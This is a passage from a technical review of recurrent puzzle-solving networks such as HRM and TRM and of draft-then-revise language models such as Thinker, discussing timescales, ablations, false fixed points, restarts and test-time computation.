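The control has eight layers, but the paper doesn't give its number of parameters. If its layers are as wide as HRM's, it has about 27 million, the same as HRM and twice as many as the model in the last column. In that case, it probably didn't fail on Sudoku and mazes for lack of parameters. Too little computation is a more plausible reason. By the paper's count, HRM does three times as much computation as the control in each round, or 48 times as much over 16 rounds. The paper therefore describes the control as a test of recurrence, not as a compute-matched baseline. The control's failure shows that one pass through eight layers is not enough for these puzzles, but it doesn't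 show whether they require more serial steps or just more computation.

On ARC-AGI-1 with one answer allowed, the control scores 1.25 points below HRM, a difference of 5 tasks out of 400. Like HRM, it trains on the demonstrations from the test tasks and votes over augmented copies, so recurrence seems to contribute little to HRM's score on these tasks. The gap is wider with two answers, but HRM's 40.3 percent is identical to the score Wang and colleagues published, so it may not come from the same experiment. The model in the last column scores far higher than either, which suggests that recurrence can help on ARC when the training is good, although that model differs from HRM in many other ways.

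### Two timescales without two modules

In Shakhvalieva and colleagues' comparison, every network with a shared module still had a fast and a slow state. A single module can work on two timescales because this only requires some of the numbers in the network's state to change more slowly than others, not the extra set of weights that a second module would add.

Glass and colleagues built such a network in November 2026. It has one module, one state and one rule, which it applies 21 times per round:

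s ← (1 − a)s + a f(s + x)

Here x is the puzzle, s is the state and f is the module's output. The network also rescales s before adding x. The state holds 512 numbers, or channels, for each cell of the puzzle, and each channel has its own fixed rate a, between 1/49 and 1. If three channels with rates of 1, 1/7 and 1/49 start at 0 and the module repeatedly outputs 1, then after seven updates they have reached 1, 0.66 and 0.13. The channels therefore range from fast ones that hold the latest result to slow ones that hold an average over many updates.

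The output layer reads only the slower half of the channels, so computations in the fast channels can affect the answer only after later updates carry their results into the slow ones. During training, Glass and colleagues also vary the rates a little from puzzle to puzzle so that the network can't rely on their exact values.

Glass and colleagues compared this network with TRM on Sudoku-Extreme. Both had 5 million parameters, made 21 updates per round and backpropagated errors through the last seven. At their best points in training, the new network solved 92.1 percent of the puzzles and TRM solved 88.3 percent, averaged over two seeds. The researchers chose these points partly using test puzzles, which slightly inflates both scores. By the end of training, TRM had fallen to 77.3 percent, while the new network scored 91.2 percent. TRM had its own tuning, so a poorly tuned baseline is unlikely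 to explain the difference.

Removing parts of the new network shows how much it depends on the slow channels. The table gives end-of-training scores for Glass's network and published scores for TRM and HRM.

| Network | Modules | Speeds in the state | Sudoku-Extreme (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 2 | Two | 55.0 |
| TRM with separate networks | 2 | Two | 82.4 |
| TRM | 1 | Two | 87.4 |
| TRM with a single state | 1 | One | 71.9 |
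| Glass's network | 1 | Many | 91.2 |
| Glass's network, all rates 1/7 | 1 | One, slow | 81.9 |
| Glass's network, no averaging (all rates 1) | 1 | One, fast | 55.0 |

Without averaging, the network solved 99.3 percent of its training puzzles but only 55.0 percent of the test puzzles, so it had enough capacity and computation but failed to generalise. Glass and colleagues argue that TRM's answer state helps in the same way as averaging, by making the network's output depend on slow, delayed updates that are less prone to overfitting. The analogy with deliberation suggests a different benefit, in which a slow process plans or checks the work of a fast one.

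Slowing every channel to the same rate recovered 27 of the 36 points lost. The remaining 9 points include both the benefit of having a range of speeds and the benefit of reading only slow channels, since a network with one rate has no fast channels to leave out. When the output layer of the full network read every channel, the average fell to 86.9 percent, but the two seeds gave 83.4 and 90.5, so that effect is uncertain. On Sudoku, different timescales are useful, and a second set of weights is unnecessary.

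This also helps reconcile two results that seem to conflict. Ge and colleagues found that a network with a single state could match HRM, while Jolicoeur-Martineau found that TRM got much worse with a single state. Glass's network solves 55 percent without any averaging, the same as HRM's published score, so a plain single-state network can equal HRM and still do far worse than TRM.

More rounds at test time continued to help. Glass and colleagues trained the network with up to 16 rounds, and without further training it solved 85.1 percent of the puzzles in 8 rounds and 96.7 percent in 64. Both runs use the same weights, so training can't explain this gain, though it could explain the gain in ARC Prize's experiment. The longer run does eight times as much sequential computation.

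The advantage of Glass's network over TRM varied by task. On six kinds of pencil puzzle, the network averaged 81.0 percent over the second half of training, compared with 73.4 for TRM, which was run only once. On ARC-AGI-1, the network scored 50.0 percent, compared with TRM's published 44.6. On mazes, the best scores were nearly equal, at 94.2 percent for Glass's network and 94.5 for TRM.

The maze tests also revealed an error in the data. A maze often has several shortest routes, and the dataset always breaks such ties in the same way. TRM's training code rotates or reflects the chosen route together with the maze, so the transformed route may not follow the tie-breaking rule used in the test answers. TRM solved 84.6 percent of the test mazes without these augmented copies, 11.7 percent with them, and 94.5 percent after Glass and colleagues corrected the routes. Augmentation therefore probably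 did not give TRM its published lead over HRM on mazes.

Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, tried the opposite change, adding a state of intermediate speed to HRM, TRM and the Universal Reasoning Model without increasing the number of parameters. They found no consistent benefit. In TRM, for example, the share of correct grid symbols was 59.9 percent without the extra state and 58.6 percent with it. The evidence is weak because the networks had very little training, on part of a single graphics card, and solved almost no complete tasks with or without the extra state. A third timescale could still help a properly trained network.

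### A contrary result from language modelling

The strongest evidence for using two speeds comes from a language model. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (Han, 2026) adapts HRM to predict the next token in web text. The resulting model, HRM-LM, has a fast module that updates at each of 12 steps and a slow module that updates at every third step. Han compares it with a flat network that applies one block of layers 12 times. The two models have almost the same number of parameters, 1,229 million and 1,218 million.

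After 10,000 training steps, HRM-LM reached a loss of 4.18 and the flat network a loss of 7.58. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. The gap of 3.4 means HRM-LM typically gave the right token about 30 times as much probability as the flat network did. Flat networks of 820 million parameters also stayed at about 7.6 in three runs, with two learning rates and several starting conditions. Han therefore attributes the limit to flat repetition itself.

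HRM-LM was also competitive with an ordinary four-layer transformer with 1.28 billion parameters. When Han tried eight combinations of training settings for each model, the best loss was 4.31 for HRM-LM and 4.54 for the transformer. With one fixed configuration and three seeds, the transformer's loss was 0.20 lower. This comparison is much closer than the one with the flat network, and which model does better depends on tuning.

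There are good reasons to doubt that the flat network was trained well enough for a fair comparison. Its loss rose from 6.40 with 474 million parameters to 7.58 with 1,218 million. A larger network has more capacity, so this pattern usually points to a failure of training. The largest flat network also started with a loss of 139, whereas assigning equal probability to all 50,257 tokens would give 10.8. A bad start can't be the whole explanation, because one of the medium-sized networks started normally, at 12.0, and still ended at 7.62.

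The flat network didn't get the eight-way search over settings either. Ordinary transformers had similar trouble. After 10,000 steps, a 12-layer transformer with 3.4 billion parameters had a loss of 5.40, while a two-layer one with 743 million parameters had a loss of 4.51. Large networks in this study evidently needed longer or better training than they got.

HRM-LM differs from the flat network in more than its two speeds. Han describes it as a flat network with several additions, including learned gates that control how much of the old state survives each update. These gates keep the numbers in the state from growing out of control, a common problem when a network repeats the same layers.

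One of Han's own ablations counts against giving HRM-LM's two modules different speeds. The loss was 4.08 when the slow module updated at every step, like the fast one, and 4.20 when it updated at every third step. The equal-speed version also took fewer steps in total and backpropagated errors through a larger share of them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed.

In another test, Han froze the slow state of a trained HRM-LM at its starting value, and the loss rose from 4.3 to 8.3. A network trained without the slow module might have learned to compensate for its absence, and the same caveat applies to the states that Anthony removed from the syllogism network.

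Other researchers have trained flat language models successfully. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) studied models that repeat a block of layers between a few ordinary layers at the start and end. It found that such models often fail because each repetition keeps too much of the old state. If a repetition multiplies part of the state by 1.1, that part grows about threefold in 12 repetitions and nearly 14,000-fold in 100. With a factor of 0.9, that part shrinks. The failed runs had learned a factor of 1 or more, while the successful runs had kept it below 1.

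Parcae, their design, keeps every such factor below 1. In a test with five learning rates, the unmodified looped model trained successfully only at the lowest, while Parcae succeeded at all five. With 1.3 billion parameters, about the size of Han's networks, Parcae scored 3.0 points higher on a collection of standard language tests than an ordinary transformer of the same size trained on the same data. This shows that a flat language model can work well at this size, but it isn't evidence that looping is more efficient, because Parcae used more computation than the transformer. Han's networks trained on less than a billion tokens and the largest Parcae model on 100 billion, so their losses aren't directly comparable.

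Training also changed how much the repetitions appeared to add. In a model with 140 million parameters, Prairie and colleagues first used the same number of repetitions for every text in a batch and then varied the number from text to text. The loss after one repetition fell from 8.99 to 3.38, while the loss after eight hardly changed, from 2.97 to 2.98. The last seven repetitions therefore reduced the loss by 6.0 under the first method but by only 0.4 under the second.

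Parcae has no slow module, but it can still have more than one timescale because it learns a separate factor for each channel of its state. Some channels can therefore keep old information longer than others, much as they do in Glass's network. Parcae's success is evidence against the need for a second module, but it doesn't show whether language models benefit from different speeds. To find out how much of Han's gap comes from different speeds, researchers could give the flat network the same gates and the same search over training settings as HRM-LM. They could then compare versions of the flat network whose channels all change at one rate with versions whose channels change at different rates.

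## What happens to the answer from one step to the next

Ablations compare separately trained networks, so they show little about how any one network arrives at its answer. In HRM and TRM, researchers can easily observe this by decoding the state after each round into a filled-in grid and comparing it with the solution. This is possible because deep supervision trains the output layer to produce a complete answer after every round.

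A final score leaves out most of how the answers change between rounds. Suppose a network solves 40 of 100 puzzles after its first round and 50 after its last. It may have corrected 10 wrong answers and kept all the right ones, or corrected 25 and changed 15 right answers to wrong ones. Another network might also finish with 50 but solve none before round 10.

Decoding shows when an answer changes, but not what caused the change. To investigate causes, researchers perturb a state and check how the answer changes. For example, they replace the state with zeros, add noise to it or copy in the state from another puzzle. They also train probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact about the puzzle from the state, such as whether a digit repeats in its row. A successful probe shows that the state contains the information, but the network may never use it.

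### A strong first step on ARC-AGI-1

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) that ARC Prize released for verifying TRM's results. They decoded its answers to the 400 public evaluation tasks after each of four recursion steps, with one answer per task. The score was 38.25 percent after the first step, 40.38 after the second, 40.13 after the third and 40.50 after the fourth, a net gain of nine tasks from the first step to the fourth. Running up to six steps, beyond the depth used in training, changed nothing.

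All these scores include a vote over 1,000 augmented copies of each task. When Roye-Azar and colleagues ran the checkpoint once, on the original version of each task, it solved 29.25 percent, compared with 40.00 percent with the vote. Voting added 10.75 points and the later steps only 2.25, so this checkpoint behaves much like a strong first pass followed by a large vote. There is little sign here that TRM can "progressively improve its answer", a description quoted in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report.

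The comparison leaves out the case of a single step without voting. Voting can outweigh occasional errors that later steps would have corrected, so those steps may improve an individual answer more than the voted one. The steps are also cycles within a round, four for this checkpoint and six for Jolicoeur-Martineau's strongest model, so the study doesn't measure what the 16 rounds of the refinement loop contribute. Roye-Azar and colleagues limit their conclusion to this checkpoint and benchmark, since later steps could matter more in a TRM trained differently.

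They also gave the checkpoint the wrong task identifiers, either random ones or one fixed identifier that belonged to no evaluation task, and the score fell to zero. They suggest that the identifier works like a key for looking up a stored program. But the identifier is TRM's only clue to the rule at test time, which makes the zero less damning, since a person who saw only the test grid would do about as badly.

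### Fixed points and false solutions

A simple rule shows how repeated computation can get stuck. The rule replaces a number x with (3x − x³)/2 and is then applied again to each result. Starting from 0.5, it gives 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98, and soon reaches 1. Starting from −0.5, it goes to −1. Both 1 and −1 are fixed points, which the rule leaves unchanged. If positive numbers stand for the right answer and negative ones for a wrong answer, the starting point decides the result, and repeating the rule doesn't correct a mistake. A number that has settled at −1 can leave it only if something pushes it past 0.

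Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found similar behaviour in HRM on Sudoku-Extreme. They plotted its state after every round and saw four patterns:

- HRM solves the puzzle within a few rounds and stays at the solution.
- It stays near a wrong answer for many rounds, then suddenly jumps to the solution.
- It wanders or oscillates and never solves the puzzle.
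- It settles at a fixed point that decodes to a wrong answer.

For one puzzle with the second pattern, Ren and Liu started HRM from many different states. It moved towards the closer of two fixed points, one correct and one false. The false one was a plausible near-solution. On the straight line from the false point to the correct one, the number of repeated digits in rows, columns and boxes rises slightly before falling to zero. A process that only reduced these repeats would therefore stay at the false point, but Ren and Liu think it is too early to say that HRM works this way.

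On a single puzzle, HRM's error typically drops quickly at first, stays level for many rounds and then falls to zero almost at once. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly from round to round, which hides these jumps and looks like gradual refinement.

HRM's one-step gradient assumes a settled state, but on very easy puzzles HRM often moves away from the solution after finding it. With only a row or a single cell left to fill in, it remained stable about 75 percent of the time, and it sometimes failed in every round on a puzzle with one blank cell. HRM had trained only on very hard puzzles. When Ren and Liu added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some blanks filled in, these failures disappeared and the score on the hard test puzzles also rose.

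Two other repairs give HRM more chances to reach the right fixed point. One swaps the digits to create nine equivalent versions of each test puzzle. The other runs ten checkpoints from the second half of training. The system ignores runs in which the halting signal never triggers and takes a majority vote among the rest.

| Repair | Sudoku-Extreme (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0 |
| Easier copies in training | 59.9 |
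| Ten checkpoints | 64.2 |
| Swapped digits | 73.2 |
| Ten checkpoints and swapped digits | 85.4 |
| All three | 96.9 |

On mazes, using ten checkpoints raised the score from 74.5 to 92.1 percent, and combining the repairs raised it to 93.3 percent. Much of the improvement comes from extra attempts, which require a lot of computation. Running nine versions of a puzzle through ten checkpoints takes 90 runs instead of one.

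Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is guessing rather than reasoning, partly because extra attempts help it so much. But even a good solving program has to guess and backtrack on these Sudokus. The better argument for their conclusion is that such a program keeps track of which guesses have failed, whereas HRM shows no sign of searching systematically.

False fixed points don't explain every failure either. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) tracked HRM's slow state through 16 rounds on 200 Sudokus. The state converged to a small region on the 93 puzzles HRM solved, but on the 107 it failed, the state generally stayed scattered and kept oscillating, which is closer to the third pattern than the fourth.

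### Which state carries the solution

Rodrigues and Kang also changed HRM's two states one at a time. On Sudoku, HRM normally fills in about 80 percent of cells correctly. Zeroing the slow state in the last round lowered this by 26 points, while zeroing the fast state in any single round they tested lowered it by no more than 1 point. When they copied in the slow state from a different puzzle, the output shifted towards that puzzle's digits. Accuracy fell by 61 points when they did this in the fifth round and by 67 points in the last. Copying in the fast state instead lowered accuracy by 2.3 points in the fifth round and 0.1 points in the last.

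This follows partly from the design, because the output layer reads only the slow state. The early replacement is more informative, since HRM still had 11 rounds to return to the original puzzle's solution and mostly did not. The result fits Jolicoeur-Martineau's view that the slow state is the current answer and the fast state is scratch work.

On mazes, the fast state carries the route for most of the run. Replacing it with the fast state from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points from the fifth round onwards. Replacing the slow state in the same way had little effect until the last round, when it reduced the share by 26 points. Yet setting the fast state to zero in any one round lowered the share by at most 4.5 points. These results are compatible if HRM can easily rebuild a missing route from the maze but does not discard a wrong route already in place.

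A state's speed therefore doesn't determine its role, contrary to the description of HRM's slow module as responsible for abstract, deliberate reasoning. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (Miyanishi and Morimura, 2026) provides further evidence from perturbing HRM and TRM. The slow state mostly affected nearby cells or cells in the same segment of the puzzle, and the wider structure of a solution built up over repeated updates. If the slow state held an overall plan, it should have influenced distant cells more directly.

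Rodrigues and Kang learned less from probes about how HRM works. From either state, a probe predicted with about 88 percent accuracy whether a Sudoku digit broke a rule. But removing the direction in the state that a probe relied on did no more harm than removing a random direction. Some probe scores are also less impressive than they look. A probe predicted with 95.7 percent accuracy whether HRM's maze path was valid, but about 93 percent of the paths are valid, so always answering "valid" would do almost as well.

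Chadha (*When to Re-Plan*, 2026) tried to give HRM's slow state an explicit planning role. The slow state periodically produces a subgoal, a direction for the fast state to move in, and the network adds it to the fast state's input for the next P updates. An extra training term rewards movement in that direction. On ARC tasks, the training loss was 1.640 without subgoals and 1.674 with a new subgoal at every update. It fell to 1.638 at P = 2 and 1.544 at P = 3, then stayed below 1.6 through P = 8. Chadha concludes that a subgoal should last three to six updates, long enough to coordinate several of them.

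The evidence for this is weak. Five runs at P = 3 averaged a loss of 1.595, and the worst reached 1.662, which is higher than the loss without subgoals. On a held-out set of related tasks, subgoals reduced the loss only from 2.316 to 2.308. The longest subgoals may not have been tested properly, because HRM makes four fast updates per round with the published settings, and the extra training term counts only subgoals that run their full length within a round.

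### Longer runs, parallel runs and new starting answers

Without retraining a network, a designer can let one run continue for longer, start several runs, or change what a run starts from.

In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two released TRM checkpoints on 1,000 very hard Sudokus for 512 rounds instead of the usual 16, with the same weights. The share of puzzles solved rose from 59.2 to 87.5 percent for the version with attention and from 74.4 to 91.9 percent for the version without it. More than two-thirds of the puzzles unsolved at round 16 therefore only needed more rounds. In the version with attention, the puzzles solved after round 16 typically took about 62 rounds. Nearly all solved puzzles stayed solved, and the few that reverted were solved again by round 512.

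Longer runs help much less on other tasks. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, trained three TRMs on each of six kinds of puzzle and ran them for up to 6,400 rounds. The table shows the average percentage of puzzles solved. In the third column, a puzzle counts as solved if any answer during the run was right. In the fourth, it counts only if the answer selected using the network's own halting score was right.

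| Puzzle | Normal run | Long run, any answer right | Long run, network chooses | Changed inputs, network chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 86.0 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 99.7 |
| Mazes | 91.6 | 91.6 | 85.1 | 99.1 |
| Light Up | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Nurikabe | 83.8 | 84.9 | 80.9 | 88.4 |
| Tapa | 72.8 | 75.4 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Heyawake | 86.4 | 87.8 | 84.3 | 94.5 |

On mazes, thousands of extra rounds produced no new solutions. They lowered accuracy when the network had to choose among its answers, because its halting score was sometimes higher for a later, wrong answer than for an earlier, right one.

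Parallel runs need a source of variation, because TRM otherwise repeats the same computation. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) adds random noise to the fast state. In one example, it ran a puzzle that TRM had failed 100 times with noise. Eight runs produced the correct answer, and the other 92 stayed in the same region of wrong answers. Parallel runs also take less time than one long run, if the hardware can process them at the same time.

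*Resample the Answer* (Illouz, 2026) compared these options on equal terms. After a normal run of 16 rounds, TRM's halting signal was used to accept or reject the answer, and each puzzle whose answer was rejected got up to 16 more runs of the same length. The table shows the percentage of initial failures that each method corrected on Sudoku-Extreme and on Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of logic puzzles.

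| Use of the extra runs | Sudoku-Extreme | Pencil puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | 74 | 16 |
| Continue with a random fast state | 74 | 19 |
| Continue with a random answer state | 89 | 34 |
| Restart with a random answer state | 88 | 40 |

The answer state, TRM's slow state, apparently keeps a failed run from recovering. Illouz suggests that TRM largely recomputes the fast state from the puzzle and the current answer, so randomising the fast state has little lasting effect. On Sudoku, restarting worked about as well as continuing. On the pencil puzzles, restarting did better after 64 runs, correcting 54 percent of failures compared with 45 percent for continuing. So for these puzzles, a second stage doesn't need to build on the first answer and may do better without it. It still needs serial computation, because every new attempt runs for 16 rounds.

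With up to 64 restarts, TRM's score rose from 85.9 to 99.4 percent on Sudoku and from 68.8 to 85.6 percent on the pencil puzzles. On average, this took the computation of only about 2 normal runs per Sudoku and 7 per pencil puzzle, because the network's halting signal is so accurate. On Sudoku, the signal rejected 140 of the 141 wrong answers and none of the 859 right ones. On the pencil puzzles, it missed an eighth of the wrong answers. Illouz used one checkpoint for each benchmark, chose the method partly using the same puzzles, and did not test it on mazes or ARC tasks.

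Shi and colleagues also found that restarting works better than trying to fix a failed run. In one test, adding random noise to a failed Sudoku state corrected no failures, but adding the same kind of noise at the start of a run corrected some. In another test, the chance of recovery fell sharply after just two rounds.

Their own method changes the input. It fills in a blank cell with a tentative digit taken from the network's lower-ranked predictions, then runs the network from the start. If this fails, it tries equivalent versions of the puzzle. In the number example, changing the input is like adding 0.3 at every repetition. This removes the false fixed point, so a number that had settled at −1 climbs to about 1.22, on the side that represents the right answer. Shi and colleagues proved that changing the input can remove false fixed points in this way in small networks trained on 4-by-4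 Sudokus. On Sudoku-Extreme, the method made about 92 percent fewer errors than the best alternative using a similar amount of computation.

### Why extra rounds help on Sudoku and hardly at all on ARC-AGI-1

The results for TRM seem to conflict. Extra rounds let it solve two-thirds of the Sudokus it would otherwise fail, but its later steps add only about 2 points on ARC-AGI-1. This is partly because the ARC study counted cycles within a round and included a vote. But ARC Prize's experiments with HRM counted whole rounds, and they also imply that later rounds add little at test time.

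A more likely explanation is that the two tasks leave different amounts of work for test time. The rules of Sudoku never change, so a network can learn them in training, but it can solve a particular grid only once it sees that grid. On the hardest puzzles, the consequences of one digit can spread through many cells. On ARC-AGI-1, a large part of the work is finding each task's rule, which HRM and TRM do in training. At test time they only have to apply it, which may take few steps. If they have learned the wrong rule, more rounds will probably apply it again. This explanation fits the score of zero with wrong identifiers, although none of these studies tests it directly.

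A task can also need few rounds when all the work happens at test time, as with mazes. In Rodrigues and Kang's tests, HRM produced a valid path for 24.7 percent of mazes after its first round and 88.7 percent after its second, then levelled off at about 93 percent. In theory, repeated layers can double the length of path they detect each time, and HRM applies 24 layers per round, so two rounds may well be enough.

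Longer runs therefore help mainly when the model is still making progress at the usual limit, but it is hard to tell in advance when that is the case. At round 16, TRM's states were still changing a great deal on the Sudokus it would later solve, but had nearly settled on most of those it had already solved. Its states also kept changing on the puzzles it never solved, so a changing state doesn't by itself show that more rounds will lead to a solution.

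The number of useful steps also varies within a single network. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) decodes a language model's prediction of the next token after each of 24 repetitions. About half of the predictions were final by the sixteenth repetition, but 19 percent changed at the last one.

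## Language models trained or arranged to answer first and revise second

HRM and TRM hold their draft answers as internal numbers, while a language model can write its draft as text, then read and improve it. Some designers train a single model to do this, and others leave the model's weights unchanged and call it several times in different roles. Either way, the system usually generates far more text than a model that answers once, so a higher score doesn't prove that revising the draft helped.

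### Two-pass decoding

A translation network normally writes from left to right and can't change a word it has already written. This can cause errors when an early word depends on a later one. In French, "the old house" is *la vieille maison*, where the first two words must agree with the third. If the network starts with the masculine *le vieux* and then writes *maison*, it can't correct the first two words.

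*Deliberation Networks* (Xia, Tian and colleagues, 2017) used two decoders, the parts of a network that write its output. The first writes a complete draft. The second rewrites the sentence with the whole draft as input, so it could find *maison* in the draft and start with *la vieille*. On a standard English-to-French test, the system scored 41.5, a record at the time, on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches human translations.

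The second decoder sees the draft, but it also adds parameters, layers and computation. A fair comparison would therefore be with a one-pass system whose single decoder is equally deep and takes as long to run. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, said the method increased training time by 50 percent and halved translation speed. The reviewer also compared it to statistical post-editing, an older technique in which a second system learns to improve a first system's translations.

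### Thinker's four stages

Many language models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes solutions and training adjusts its weights to make the rewarded ones more likely. In the simplest version, a solution earns 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. If a model tries three bad approaches before it finds a good one, the reward makes the whole text more likely, including the bad approaches.

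Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Thinker*, argue that this produces long, hesitant searches because the model never directly practices finding a promising approach quickly or checking one with confidence. They instead split each problem into four stages, each with its own reward.

| Stage | What the model does | Token limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast answer | Solves the problem briefly | 1,000 | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
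| Verification | Judges whether the fast answer is right | 6,000 | 1 − p for a correct "yes", p for a correct "no" |
| Slow answer | Looks for a different answer | 6,000 | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| Summary | Restates the slow solution concisely | 1,000 | 1 for reaching the slow answer, minus a penalty for unlikely wording |

In the verification reward, p is the recent accuracy of the fast answers. If p is 0.3, a model that always answers "yes" is correct 30 percent of the time and receives 0.7 for each correct verdict, an average of 0.21. A model that always answers "no" is correct 70 percent of the time and receives 0.3 for each correct verdict, which also averages 0.21. Perfect verdicts would average 0.42, so the model has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones to do better than 0.21.

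The summary stage distils the second stage into the first pass. Its prompt repeats the original question, which trains the model to go straight from the question to a short solution. Each summary is penalised by 0.001 times the negative logarithm of the probability that the model would write it as a fast answer. For a 400-token summary in which each token had a probability of 0.6, the penalty is about 0.2. Summaries under 300 tokens receive no reward, because the model sometimes gave very short answers despite the penalty.

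During training, the program checks the model's answers against the correct answer to decide what happens next. If the fast answer is right, the exercise ends after the verification stage, whatever the model's verdict. If it is wrong, the model continues to the slow answer and, if that is right, to the summary. In use, the program relies on the model's own verdict instead. The fast answer is final if the verdict is "yes"; otherwise the model gives a slow answer, which is always final. The summary stage never runs in use.

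The slow stage is therefore not trained on problems that the fast stage has already solved. After training, a mistaken "no" sends it such a problem, with a prompt saying that the right answer is incorrect. Thinker also has to verify every fast answer, however easy the question. De Neys made this objection to running both systems all the time, although Thinker does skip the slow answer when the verdict is "yes".

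### Where Thinker's gain comes from

Chung and colleagues trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters each on 129,000 mathematics questions. One was the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the other was a related model already trained on reasoning traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. As a baseline, they trained each model on the same questions with ordinary reinforcement learning, which allowed one response of up to 8,000 tokens and gave one reward. Each kind of training took about seven days on the same hardware. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks, as reported in the preprint.

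| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Model distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 3.8 | 35.3 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 24.9 | 45.9 |
| Thinker, fast answer | 26.8 | 37.6 |
| Thinker, final answer | 27.9 | 49.8 |

Chung and colleagues' NeurIPS version has somewhat different averages. For Qwen, ordinary reinforcement learning scores 25.6, Thinker's fast answer 25.2 and its final answer 27.3. For the distilled model, the final answer rises to 51.0 and the baseline stays at 45.9.

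The published version changes the explanation for Qwen's gain. In the preprint, the fast answer alone beat the baseline by 1.9 points and the later stages added 1.1, so most of the gain seemed to come from a better first pass. In the published version, the fast answer is 0.4 points below the baseline and the later stages add 2.1. In both versions, Qwen's fast answer roughly matches ordinary reinforcement learning with an eighth of the token limit.

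Comparing Thinker's final answers with its fast answers greatly overstates what the four stages add to ordinary training, because the distilled model's baseline also reasons at length. In the preprint, the later stages add 12 points to the distilled model's fast-answer score. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, they raise the score from 11.5 to 35.6 percent, but the baseline reaches 35.4 percent without them.

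The gain is also uneven. About a third of the distilled model's average improvement comes from one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with four options each. The baseline scored 25.7 percent, about what guessing would give. Thinker scored 30.1 with its fast answer and 36.1 after the later stages. For Qwen, the later stages lowered the score on these questions from 26.4 to 23.7.

Chung and colleagues did not match the number of tokens used by Thinker and the baseline. At inference, Thinker can generate up to 13,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 for the baseline, and its responses were generally longer. A higher limit might not have helped the baseline, since they found that 8,000 worked best for the distilled model, but they could have used the extra tokens to give it a second attempt, for example. Some of Thinker's extra text also looks wasteful. The model used fewer words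 like "wait" and "alternatively", but in the verification stage it often confirmed an answer and then checked it again. Only the last verdict counts, so this repetition is not penalized.

In one ablation, Chung and colleagues trained Qwen without the summary stage. Its fast accuracy dropped from 26.8 to 24.8 percent, but its final accuracy stayed at 27.8. The summaries apparently improved the first pass, as intended, and the later stages compensated when the summaries were missing. The gap between first and final answers was 1.1 points with the summary stage and 3.0 without it, which fits the idea that training can move work from the second stage into the first pass. The effect on the fast answer is uncertain because the 2.0-point drop is only slightly larger than the 1.6 points by which the fast score changed between the two versions of the paper.

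Another experiment kept the later stages of the distilled model but replaced its fast answers with those of earlier checkpoints. With a checkpoint whose fast accuracy was only 28.9 percent, final accuracy was 49.2 percent, almost the same as before. With the original, untrained model's fast answers, it fell to 36.3 percent. Chung and colleagues suggest that a very poor first answer gives the later stages no meaningful starting point. The untrained model may also have often run out of tokens before reaching an answer, and such drafts would have been rare late in training. The baseline scored 45.9 percent without a draft, so a bad draft can be worse than none. Similarly, starting TRM afresh on pencil puzzles corrected more failures than letting it continue.

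Neither experiment tests the effect of the separate rewards. Researchers could test it by keeping all four stages and rewarding only the final answer. If the distilled model still scored about 50 percent, the stages themselves would explain the gain, whereas a drop back to 46 percent would mean the rewards explained it. Researchers could also add a short-answer exercise to ordinary reinforcement learning to see whether practice at quick solutions is enough to improve long ones.

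### Training a model towards a fast or slow style

Thinker's stages differ in their tasks and token limits. In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) tried to change only a model's answering style. They assembled 2,000 questions based on ten mental shortcuts that Kahneman describes, and paired each question with an intuitive and a deliberative answer. An expert wrote one example for each shortcut, GPT-4o generated the rest, and the expert revised about a fifth of the responses.

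One question is whether a fasting diet is effective. The intuitive answer is that it obviously works, because celebrities follow it and are in great shape. The deliberative answer is that it depends on scientific evidence and a person's health. The deliberative answers were originally much longer than the intuitive ones, so the researchers had GPT-4o adjust the lengths until the two kinds averaged 82 and 84 tokens.

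They then trained models with preference optimisation, which makes one answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. A fast-style model learned to prefer the intuitive answers, and a slow-style model learned to prefer the deliberative ones. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with DPO, one such method. The first four benchmarks test arithmetic and the last two test common sense.

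| Benchmark | Original model | Fast style | Slow style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.4 |
| AddSub | 82.5 | 80.8 | 89.9 |
| SingleEq | 90.7 | 77.2 | 94.4 |
| SVAMP | 80.5 | 78.0 | 85.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.4 | 72.8 | 71.4 |
| StrategyQA | 67.6 | 68.2 | 60.9 |

Ziabari and colleagues attribute the pattern to how firmly the models commit to an answer. Slow-style models assigned lower probabilities to the words they wrote and used more hedges such as "might" and "possibly". The researchers think this helps a model explore other routes in arithmetic, where an early mistake ruins the result. Fast-style models committed to an answer sooner on common-sense questions, which could help if the first association is usually right and further reasoning only adds doubt.

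The explanation is plausible for arithmetic, but the models' answers differed in length as well as style, even though the training answers were matched for length. In testing, the researchers let each model answer freely, then prompted it again for an answer in the required format. The slow-style model wrote more in response to this second prompt, which may have given it extra serial steps. Length is unlikely to explain all of the gains, because a second training method, SimPO, produced a much smaller difference in length and about the same gains on AddSub and SingleEq.

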